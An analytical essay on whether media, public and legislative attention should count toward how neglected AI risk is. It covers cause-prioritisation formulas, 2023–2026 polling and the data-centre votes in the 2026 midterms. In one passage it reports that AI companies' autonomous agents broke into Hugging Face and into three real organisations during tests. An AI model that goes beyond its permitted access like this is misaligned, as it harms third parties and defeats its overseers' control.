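# Whether political and public attention counts as a resource for AI risk

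## What neglectedness measures and what attention consists of

Neglectedness measures how few resources a problem already receives. Grantmakers and career advisers use it as a rough guide to how much good one more dollar or year of work would do. The idea is most common in effective altruism, a movement of people who compare ways of doing good by their results. They usually measure neglectedness by counting money and full-time workers.

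Since 2023 AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, has also drawn newspaper coverage, public worry, and the time of legislators and their aides. Grants and salaries capture little of this attention. If attention counts as a resource, AI risk is less neglected than it appears from spending alone, and another dollar probably does less good there than donors think. If attention instead makes each dollar go further, another dollar probably does more good than they think. Knowing what neglectedness is used for helps settle which is right, and explaining that takes a little algebra.

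### The three factors

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, gives a quantitative version of the method. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, credits the original framework to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. A donor wants to know a problem's marginal value, which is the good that one more unit of resources would do, given what people already spend. Estimating that directly is hard, so 80,000 Hours splits it into scale (how good it would be to solve the problem), solvability (what fraction of the problem a doubling of resources would solve) and neglectedness (how many resources already go to it). Other writers call scale "importance" and solvability "tractability".

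The three factors multiply. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes the product out in units:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), a researcher at Oxford, gave the same product in calculus, in a talk that likened doing good to mining for gold. With V for value, S for the share of the problem solved and W for the total work going into it, his version is:

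dV/dW = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ (dW/W)) × (1/W)

The middle term is an elasticity, the share of a solution that a given proportional increase in work brings. The last term is one divided by the total work. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, but defended it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. He also preferred the word "uncrowdedness", because some people say "neglected" when they mean that a problem deserves more resources. A problem can deserve more resources and still be crowded. The world might rightly spend an enormous sum on climate change while one further dollar does more good somewhere else.

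### Why a smaller total suggests a better dollar

The case for favouring uncrowded problems rests on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours thinks the decline is most likely logarithmic. If R is the resources a problem receives each year and k is a constant for that problem, then:

value = k × ln(R) + a constant, and so the value of one more dollar = k/R

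Under this rule every doubling of R produces the same amount of progress, about 0.69k, but doubling from $1 billion costs a thousand times more than doubling from $1 million. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares a problem that receives $1 billion a year with one that receives $10 billion. Doubling the funding for either might solve a tenth of the problem, but it costs ten times as much for the second, so progress on that one is about ten times harder.

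In two posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt explained why the benefit from work in a field might grow logarithmically with resources. He imagined a field made up of many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with hard problems no more valuable on average than easy ones. If people solve the easiest first, each tenfold step up in difficulty contains a similar number of problems and yields a similar total benefit, but takes about ten times the resources of the step before. Total benefit then grows with the logarithm of resources, so a field with 1,000 units of resources gets about a fifth as much from the next unit as it got at 200. In his simulation of 100 problems, where researchers worked on all of them in parallel without knowing how hard each one was, the figure was closer to a quarter. Cotton-Barratt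 wrote that the argument should also roughly hold for lobbying for a range of related policy changes.

The logarithm is a first approximation, and Cotton-Barratt expected it to fail near the beginning and end of a field. He cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones, where returns therefore fall off more slowly. A commenter under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* called the logarithm "an ignorance prior", an assumption for people who know nothing particular about the problem. When COVID emerged, going from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have done a great deal. The same commenter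 noted that early work is often valuable because it spurs later spending, which is one of the effects people hope attention will have.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another forum post, argues that diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that the neglected problem is the better use of resources. One reason is that k in the formula differs between problems, and a small R does not help if k is tiny. 80,000 Hours adds that neglectedness is a good sign only where others have ignored a problem for bad reasons.

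Even so, the size of R matters a lot in practice. On the 80,000 Hours scoring scale, neglectedness spans six orders of magnitude and solvability four, and the post on tractability puts the real spread of solvability at only two or three orders of magnitude for problems that people choose to analyse. A fivefold error in R causes a fivefold error in the estimated value of the next dollar.

### What people put into the total

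80,000 Hours already counts something close to public attention when it scores how crowded a problem is. Its table has columns for annual spending, full-time staff and "active supporters", though it doesn't specify how active a supporter has to be. A problem with $100 million a year gets the same score as one with 1,000 staff or one with a million active supporters, which implies that a full-time worker is worth about $100,000 a year and an active supporter about $100. Scorers are told to use whichever column shows the most crowding, without adding the columns together. A problem with $200 million a year and ten million active supporters would therefore score as though it had $1 billion a year.

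Other sources use the word "attention" but measure dollars. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) describes how Open Philanthropy chose causes while she was its managing director. She defines neglectedness by how much attention a problem receives now and is likely to receive later. For lead poisoning, she estimates "relevant" spending, meaning money that targets the problem through channels a philanthropist might also fund, at $10–15 million a year. 80,000 Hours tells readers to ask how many people have heard of an issue, but calls the resources devoted to it the most objective measure.

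Whether attention counts as a resource makes no difference to the product if the analyst re-estimates tractability with the attention in mind. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about what it calls indirect effort, such as general biomedical research that happens to help with ageing. It leaves indirect effort out of neglectedness and accounts for it in solvability: if others have already done much of the work, doubling the direct effort will solve less. Attention could be treated the same way, but the adjustment may be hard to make. Oehlsen reports that tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to assess, and that many causes land in a vague middle range where she cannot tell them apart. An analyst who gives two problems the same tractability score for that reason has not corrected for attention, so the ranking depends on what was counted in R.

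### Five kinds of attention

"Attention" covers at least five things, and they behave differently enough that a single price for all of them is hard to defend.

| Kind | Unit | Who controls it | Can money buy it? | Can anyone store it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media coverage | Articles, minutes of airtime | Editors, producers, online platforms | In part: advertising and press officers, but not an editor's judgement | No |
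| Public concern | Share of people who say they are worried when a pollster asks | Nobody | Indirectly, through campaigns | In part: opinions outlast the news but can fade |
| Salience | Share of people who name the problem unprompted, or its rank against others | Nobody, and rival problems affect it | Indirectly, and with little certainty | Barely: the next crisis can displace it |
| Legislators' time | Hours of hearings, debate and negotiation | Legislators, committee chairs, party leaders | Not lawfully, though lobbyists can pay for chances to make a case | No, though a law outlasts the hours that went into it |
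| Staff capacity | Full-time posts, or hours adjusted for expertise | Legislators, agency heads and those who set their budgets | Largely: salaries, training, fellowships | Yes, for as long as trained people stay |

Concern and salience are easy to confuse. A person can be very worried about AI when a pollster raises it and never think of it otherwise. The same person can also worry about ten problems at once. Surveys of salience, however, often allow only one answer to "what is the most important problem?" The shares then sum to 100%, so one problem's share can rise only if another's falls. This is partly an artefact of the question, so such a survey cannot by itself show that people have stopped caring about a problem.

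Staff capacity is the kind of attention closest to what the framework already counts. It consists of salaried posts, so an analyst can convert it to dollars with some confidence. But if a foundation pays for a fellow in a legislator's office, the grant is already counted as money, so adding the fellow's hours would count the same resource twice. Legislators' time has no comparable market price. A donor can pay for research that a committee might use, but the committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing.

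Whether attention can be stored matters because R measures resources per year, and some kinds of attention build up while others vanish. 80,000 Hours makes a related point about money. Malaria nets last about two years, so the relevant total is spending within that window, whereas for a malaria vaccine it is everything ever spent on the research. News coverage is more like the nets, because fifty articles that a newspaper ran on AI last year don't add to its coverage this year. An aide's understanding of how AI companies test their models is more like the vaccine research, because it builds up for as long as the aide stays in the job.

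Units of attention, such as articles, don't show whether the attention helps reduce AI risk. Money in a safety research budget is at least meant to reduce the risk. An article about AI catastrophe might prompt a regulator to act, or it might persuade readers that the subject is hype, and either would add equally to a count of articles.

The tractability post suggests a way around some of this. If the formula uses another resource in place of dollars, such as researcher-hours, the product gives the marginal value of that resource. One could then ask what another million dollars would do and what another hundred hours of a committee's time would do, without adding them up. That is probably more careful, but a donor still needs to know whether the committee's hours change what the million dollars achieves.

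### Four views and one invented example

Writers who take up that question give four broad answers. On the input view, people use up attention in reducing a risk, so it belongs in R alongside money. On the result view, attention is an output of money and work that analysts have already counted, and what matters is whether it leads to action. This position came up in replies to *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected*, a 2023 forum thread about AI safety. On the multiplier view, attention is not part of R but raises or lowers what each dollar or hour achieves. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues for a positive effect, because extra support for a cause attracts allies and makes it harder to ignore. On the finite-good view, newspapers, publics and legislatures have room for only so many issues, and causes compete for places.

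Readers can use the two-problem example to compare these views on the same figures. Both problems are invented, as are the prices on attention.

| | Money per year | Attention, priced per year |
|---|---|---|
| Problem One | $200 million | $800 million |
| Problem Two | $400 million | $100 million |

The problems are equally important and equally tractable, so both have the same k. If we count only money and measure R in millions of dollars, another million dollars does k/200 units of good on Problem One and k/400 on Problem Two. If k is 100, that is 0.5 units and 0.25 units, so a dollar does twice as much good on Problem One.

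The advantage shrinks for large gifts. A donor giving $200 million would get about 69 units from Problem One and 41 from Problem Two, a ratio of 1.7. If the gift went to Problem One, both problems would then have $400 million, and a donor following Oehlsen's rule of equalising marginal returns would split further money evenly. The advantage also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With the square-root returns that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields, the first dollar to Problem One would do about 1.4 times as much good as one to Problem Two.

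A twofold gap is modest by the standards of people who rank problems. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, it comes to 0.6 of a point, and the organisation regards any difference of three points or fewer as a close call. Still, Problem One comes out ahead when only money is counted, even though people already give it eight times as much attention, measured by price, as they give Problem Two.

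## How much attention AI risk has received since 2023

AI has drawn a great deal of attention since 2023. The chance that it causes a catastrophe seems to have drawn much less, a good part of it in short bursts. The amount is hard to measure because few pollsters ask about catastrophe, and most counts of articles or speeches combine it with topics such as chatbots, jobs and electricity bills. Donors therefore can't use the figures for AI as a whole to judge how crowded AI risk is.

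### Spring 2023 and the press

The first burst of attention lasted eleven weeks, starting on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. On 29 March *Time* ran an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s. He argued that six months was far too little and that governments should shut development down. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in early May to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of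 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Even these events raised concerns besides catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, so a researcher who sorts coverage by topic has to decide how to classify stories about it.

Google searches for existential risk from AI rose steeply in spring 2023, then fell back towards their earlier level within the year. Search data show that people were curious, but not what they concluded. Google also publishes relative interest rather than the number of searches, so an analyst can see a peak but can't convert it into a quantity to compare with dollars.

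Press attention to AI as a whole outlasted the burst of attention to AI risk. In December 2025, *Time* named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). That choice drew a very large audience's attention to the people who build AI, but not necessarily to the risk of catastrophe.

### Legislators' time

The US Congress took up the subject that spring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack.

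In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI for his colleagues. One dealt with risk, alignment and what his office called "doomsday scenarios". Most of the others covered subjects such as the workforce, elections, privacy and copyright. One in nine is a crude estimate of the share of senators' time that went to catastrophic risk, and probably somewhat low, since the subject could also come up in the opening forum and the one on national security. But this is one of the few cases where the agenda separates catastrophic risk from other AI issues.

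Longer data series don't separate attention to AI risk from attention to AI in general. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. The total rose by 21.3% from 2023 to 2024, reaching about nine times its 2016 level. Mentions are a weak proxy for time spent, because a passing remark about AI in farm machinery counts as much as a day's debate on extinction. Still, the series shows that legislators were talking about AI more each year, and that the rise began well before GPT-4.

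Diplomats also gave AI risk some attention. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with a co-founder of Anthropic among the speakers. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November, and most of the summit's sessions on risk dealt with catastrophic risks.

### July to November 2026

AI risk returned to the news in the second half of 2026 because of what AI companies' own systems had done. In July OpenAI found that during a test its autonomous AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a call for companies and governments to coordinate the speed of AI development, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. On 23 September Altman and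 Amodei briefed the Security Council.

At the same time, the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November brought AI into local politics through data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. By the autumn voters were hearing about AI from several sources at once, so it is hard to attribute any change in the polls to a particular event.

### Concern is high, but no higher than in 2023

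Gallup and Bentley University have the best survey series on public concern about AI because they have asked the same questions since 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of US adults say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% say it does more good than harm and 52% say it does equal amounts of both.

Concern on this measure fell for two years from 40% in 2023, then rose sharply in one year to return to that level in 2026. If attention simply accumulated as concern, we would expect the 2026 figure to be well above the 2023 one.

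Adults aged 18 to 29 are an exception. The share of them who see more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Since the national figure barely moved between 2023 and 2026, older adults must on the whole have become slightly less negative. The same survey suggests that people have jobs and business conduct in mind. It found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, and that only 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Neither answer measures concern about catastrophe, and the "more harm than good" option does not distinguish people who fear extinction from people who are tired of fake videos.

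Other polls found majority concern before the summer. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reported for NBC News in March that 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. The same month, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that about four in five millennials, Gen Xers and baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Of all respondents, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

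The breaches of July to September don't seem to have much changed the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly. Before the breaches, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in a May poll by the Economist and YouGov. Afterwards, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in an October poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and the gaps between their results are wide enough to hide a real shift of a few points, but a jump of twenty points would probably have been visible.

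Support for caution is even broader than worry. Balara reported in December 2025 that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The question about standards included a tradeoff, but respondents weren't asked what they would give up on health care or prices to get such standards, which is closer to what a legislator needs to know.

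Questions about very advanced AI are rarer. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far outperform people. This is closer to what donors mean by AI risk than anything else above. But a voter could oppose such systems because they would take everyone's job, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on opposition due to fear of catastrophe.

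### Salience is close to zero

The standard US measure of salience is a question that Gallup asks every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers write down people's answers without offering a list, and Gallup sorts them into categories afterwards. People may name more than one problem, so someone who puts inflation first can also name AI, and the shares can add up to more than 100%. They added up to 133% in July 2026, when Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone.

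Hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked Americans in 2026 what the country's most important problem was. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", stood at less than half a percent in May, June and July and at 1% in August and September. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living.

Two consecutive readings of 1% might be a small effect of the summer's events, but they are too little to call a trend. The category had not reached that level in any other two consecutive months since November 2025. But 1% of a sample that size is about a dozen people, so a few answers determine whether the published figure is 1% or an asterisk. An earlier edition of the table (Gallup, 2026) also shows the category at 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, before any of the breaches.

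Gallup's published table has no separate line for AI, so it could understate concern about AI. Some answers about AI may be counted under "other non-economic" problems, which 2–5% of respondents named from March to July 2026. Even if all of those answers and all "technology" answers were about AI, the total would not have passed about 6% in any of those months. Some people who fear losing their job to AI may also be counted under unemployment, which 1% named in July. The technology category, however, presumably includes complaints about phones and social media.

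A problem can get attention and still score low on this question. Environment, pollution and climate change together also scored 1% in July, after decades of news coverage, activism and legislation. Most problems score low because a few large ones dominate the answers.

Answers to the question can change quickly after sudden events, however. In 2026, the year of the US war with Iran, the share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February to 8% in April. The agent breaches that came to light in July had not produced a comparable rise for AI by September. News about AI risk reached people who already told pollsters they were worried, but it didn't displace their main worries.

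The dollar value assigned to attention depends more on the choice between concern and salience than on any other choice in these data. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, and on the 80,000 Hours scale an active supporter is worth about $100 a year. Counting everyone who sees more harm than good in AI as a supporter would give a value of about $10.5 billion a year. Counting only the 1% who name technology as a top problem would give $270 million. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because neither group consists of active supporters and both poll questions are about AI or technology in general. Still, the choice of poll question changes the value by a factor of 39, compared with the factor of two that separated the invented problems when only money counted.

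Forecasters expect AI's salience to grow. By July 2026, 96 people had answered *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their combined estimate for January 2028 was 11.7%, which would put AI about level with the cost of living in July's table. One counterargument on the page is that all technology issues together had stayed below half a percent despite three years of news. Readings since then provide little evidence for either view.

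### What the midterms added

The November elections gave voters a chance to act on their views, which ordinary surveys do not. Polls from around the elections seem contradictory at first. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) cites an October NBC poll, and *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gives NBC's exit poll. EconoTimes reports two more polls from October. The table compares these results with those from Gallup's monthly question.

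| What respondents had to do | Subject | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problems, with no list | Computers and technology | 1% | Gallup |
| Say what drove their vote | AI | 1%, the lowest of all options | Mills |
| Choose the most important issue facing the country | AI data centres | 3% | Reason |
| Rate how important an issue was to their vote | Data-centre construction | 30% "extremely important" | EconoTimes |
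| Say whether an issue was among the most important in their vote | AI | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Say how large a factor an issue was in their vote | Data centres | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" | Nazzaro and Frazin |

Most of the spread comes from how the questions were asked. In the first three rows, respondents had to rank issues or at least volunteer an answer. In the last three, they could rate every issue highly, and many did. In AP-NORC's October survey, the source of the 35%, the economy scored 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the war with Iran 64%. AI was last among the issues that EconoTimes lists. In the exit polls, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor (CBS News, 2026), but those who had to pick one top issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second. The 56% for data centres is therefore closer to a measure of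 concern than of salience, even though the question was about votes.

*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, disagrees with people who took the 3% as proof that the issue mattered little to voters. It argues that nobody would have named data centres in 2024, and that many voters who chose the cost of living were partly angry about electricity prices, which they blame on data centres. The first point is fair, since a move from nothing to 3% in two years is fast. The second is harder to check, and the same reasoning could credit part of the cost-of-living vote to almost any issue that affects prices. *Reason* also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished them.

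Local votes were much less ambiguous. Mills counts 41 local measures on data centres or related development, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. In Cygnal's poll, AI came last as a reason for voting, but when asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. People who rarely think of an issue unprompted can still vote heavily one way when it is on the ballot.

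Public opposition to data centres may have little to do with AI risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When researchers asked respondents for reasons in their own words, 28% raised environmental damage, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% voiced a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and that group would include people worried about surveillance or jobs as well as any worried about catastrophe.

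Some evidence links opposition to data centres more closely to worries about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters oppose a data centre nearby, while people who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks wider anxieties about AI shaped how people saw data centres, though he doesn't regard the complaints about water and electricity as irrational. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser on the same panel, said voters in Texas and Michigan were angrier that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control than about any one thing AI had done.

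Counting the whole data-centre backlash as attention to AI catastrophe would overstate that attention several times over. Leaving it out entirely would also be a mistake, though probably a smaller one, because some of the 13% presumably have the larger risks in mind. One respondent in the August survey wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which could refer to the larger risks or to smaller ones.

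## The view that attention is an input to be counted with money

Donors paid for little of the attention that AI risk has received since 2023. Senators attended nine closed forums, editors sent reporters to cover open letters, and many people spent time reading the coverage. On the input view, all of this belongs in R, the resources that a problem receives each year, because people spent something scarce on the problem. An analyst who holds this view therefore has to put a price on the attention.

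### Why attention is scarce

Economists treated attention as a resource long before anyone worked on AI policy. Harold Hotelling wrote in 1938 that demand for people's attention exceeded the supply, and he proposed taxing advertisers for using it, as Balles, Matter and Stutzer recount in *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (2024). Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that information consumes its recipients' attention, so a society with plenty of information runs short of attention.

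The shortage of attention is easiest to see in a legislature. No AI law can pass until someone drafts it, a committee considers it and party leaders find time for a vote. An aide who spends an hour on AI can't spend that hour on farm policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Congress is struggling to get its work done*, the US House of Representatives worked three days one week in June 2026 and was out of session the next, while bills on cryptocurrency taxes, highways and farming were waiting.

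The number of people who can do this work has barely grown in almost half a century. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 8,831 House staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023. Committee staff, who do much of the detailed work on bills, fell by 38% over the same period, from 1,891 to 1,170. Most of the counts come from telephone directories, so they are approximate, but errors in the listings are unlikely to explain so large a fall in committee staff. A member's office averages 15 people, and the eight or so based in Washington have to cover every subject that Congress votes on. More money could not expand these offices by much, because the law limits each one to 18 permanent employees, about a fifth more than the current average.

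Senior congressional aides think the shortage matters. In the survey behind the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress* (2017), 67% of them called it very important that members have adequate time and resources to consider policy, but only 6% were very satisfied that they do, and 62% were dissatisfied, according to figures published by the think tank Brookings. Aides have an interest in saying that Congress needs more resources. Conditions may also have improved since the survey, as The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship* reports that many measures of capacity rose between early 2022 and late 2023.

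The case for counting media coverage is different, because coverage can replace something donors would otherwise buy. If a foundation had considered spending $5 million to tell the public about AI risk in 2021, it would have found hardly anyone else doing so. By the summer of 2023, newspapers and broadcasters had told much of the audience for free, so the foundation's easiest opportunities had gone, just as if another foundation had paid for a campaign. An analyst who counts only grants would give the foundation the same R in both years. This would make the problem look more neglected in 2023 than it was, and the foundation would overestimate what its $5 million could do.

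I think this is the strongest part of the input view.

 It applies mainly to donors whose money would itself buy attention, though, since newspaper coverage doesn't use up the easy problems in technical research.

### How attention acquires a price

Adding attention to money requires a price, and legislators don't openly sell their time. Cotton (2015), in *Competing for Attention*, shows how a price can arise anyway. He models a policymaker who has time to study only one proposal before adopting one:

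1. Several interest groups each put forward a proposal. Each group knows how good its own proposal is, but the policymaker doesn't.
2. Each group chooses how much to contribute to the policymaker, and loses the money whether or not it succeeds.
3. The policymaker studies the proposal of the group that gave the most, and learns exactly how good it is.
4. The policymaker infers the quality of the other proposals from the size of their groups' contributions, and adopts the one that seems best.

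Every group gains the same amount, v, if the policymaker adopts its proposal. Cotton looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no group can improve on by changing its own. He finds equilibria in which groups with better proposals always give more, and in which no group gives more than:

largest contribution = v × (chance that the group's proposal is the best one)

Suppose there are two groups, v is $100,000, and each proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A group with a proposal of quality 0.8 has an 80% chance of having the better one, so it gives at most $80,000. A group with a proposal of quality 0.5 gives at most $50,000. If both give the maximum, the policymaker studies the first proposal, correctly infers from the $50,000 that the second is worse, and adopts the first.

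Neither group gains by giving a different amount. If the weaker group gave $90,000, it would win the policymaker's attention, but the policymaker would then see that its proposal was only 0.5 and adopt the other one. If the stronger group gave $40,000, the policymaker would study the rival proposal instead and assume the stronger group's was 0.4.

Cotton concludes that a policymaker who sells attention to the highest bidder can learn the quality of every proposal while studying only one, and will adopt the best. In this model, contributions buy only a hearing, and the policymaker chooses among the proposals on their merits. He cites several empirical studies suggesting that groups do contribute to gain access, and quotes an interest group's representative who said "you have to be able to talk to them".

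The conclusion depends on strong assumptions: every proposal has a group with money behind it, the policymaker cares about quality, and studying a proposal reveals its quality perfectly. The last assumption fits AI policy badly because nobody knows how well a proposed safety rule would work on systems that companies haven't built yet. A large contribution may therefore show only that a group is confident. Cotton also finds that the policymaker does not become fully informed by charging a fixed price for access. But the input view doesn't depend on his full result, because it requires only that a legislator's attention is limited and that groups would pay for it. If both are true, a problem that gets a free hearing has received something of value.

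### Pricing by wages

The simplest way to price an aide's time is to use the aide's salary. If 100 aides each earn $120,000 a year and spend 10% of their time on AI risk, their attention is worth $1.2 million a year. That salary is realistic for a senior aide. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) puts median pay in 2025 at $122,657 for a legislative director, who runs an office's policy work, and $80,110 for a legislative assistant. If all 100 aides were legislative assistants earning the median, the total would be about $0.8 million.

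These sums are too small to change most rankings. Adding $1.2 million to the $200 million that Problem One receives would raise its R by 0.6%. The Senate had 6,019 staff in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (2023). If all staff in both chambers, including those who answer the phones, gave a tenth of their time to one problem, at a full-time cost of $120,000 each, the cost would be about $183 million. A tenth of the salaries of the 535 voting members would add $9 million. Even under these very generous assumptions, the total is less than a quarter of the $800 million assigned to Problem One's attention in the invented example.

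Wages probably understate the value of policymakers' time, because public budgets and pay rules set them. Members of Congress earn $174,000, or about $87 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, and a committee chair who can decide whether a bill gets a hearing earns no more than a new member. After inflation, members' pay fell by 34% between 2001 and 2025, according to figures from the Congressional Research Service. Pricing attention by wages would imply that an hour of a member's time became a third less valuable, though nothing suggests that members had more hours to spare.

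Wages also leave out the cost of replacing expertise. Awan (2026), in *Testimony of Omar Awan*, told a House subcommittee that high turnover has hidden costs in training time, lost expertise and reduced capacity to legislate. Awan spent more than 22 years in the House's administration and now runs an organisation that analyses congressional pay, so he has an interest in the subject. But his point is hard to dispute, since an aide who has followed AI for three years can earn the same salary as one who started last week.

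### Pricing by the cost of the same audience

Media coverage has no set price, but advertisers buy audiences every day. An analyst could therefore put a monetary value on coverage of AI risk by estimating what it would cost to get the same number of people to spend the same number of minutes on the subject.

The most detailed figures come from Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, which takes its name from a charity evaluator known for publishing its calculations. They wanted to help donors compare video channels, but a figure for minutes per dollar also gives a price per minute. Their measure is:

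quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight

They used creators' own viewing data where they could get it, and otherwise assumed that people watched a third of each video. They then divided by cost, including the value of creators' unpaid time and subtracting any revenue.

The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and usually falls between 0.1 and 100, though Abramovitch and Chen suggest it could reach a billion for an audience of only the US president. The fidelity weight reflects how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has long made AI safety explainers. The message weight runs from 1, for the message a donor most wants people to hear, to −1, for its exact opposite.

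By this measure, good channels produce 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen compare this with advertising, which gets about 8 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an advertisement for a training programme, cites about 120 unadjusted minutes per dollar for AI safety video and calls the gap "attention arbitrage". In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risks, estimated 254 minutes per dollar for its work with newspapers and magazines. The founder warned that the audience figures might be too high.

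The table uses these rates to price the same audience, 100 million people who each spend two minutes on a subject.

| Way of reaching the audience | Minutes per dollar, unadjusted | Cost of 200 million minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | 8 | $25 million |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | $25 million |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 | $20 million |
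| Making AI safety videos (Mox) | 120 | $1.7 million |
| Getting articles into the press (Existential Risk Observatory) | 254 | $0.8 million |

The most expensive method costs about 30 times as much as the cheapest. Some of that gap comes from costs the figures leave out. The advertising figures exclude the cost of making the advertisement, for example, and one commenter noted that a fair estimate for video as a whole would have to include channels that failed. The audiences also differ, and another commenter doubted that the people reached by paid advertisements are equally valuable, since they didn't choose to watch.

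Critics also disputed the data and the weights. Michael Trazzi, who runs two of the channels, calculated 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar for his short clips, while Abramovitch and Chen had calculated 18. They disagreed partly over whether to count weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid, as Abramovitch insisted on doing. Trazzi also put the combined quality weight for his longer videos at 2.7 rather than 0.2. Miles said the post had overstated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, and so underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Abramovitch and Chen presented their estimates as a first attempt and invited corrections, but errors of this size would matter a lot to anyone using the figures as prices.

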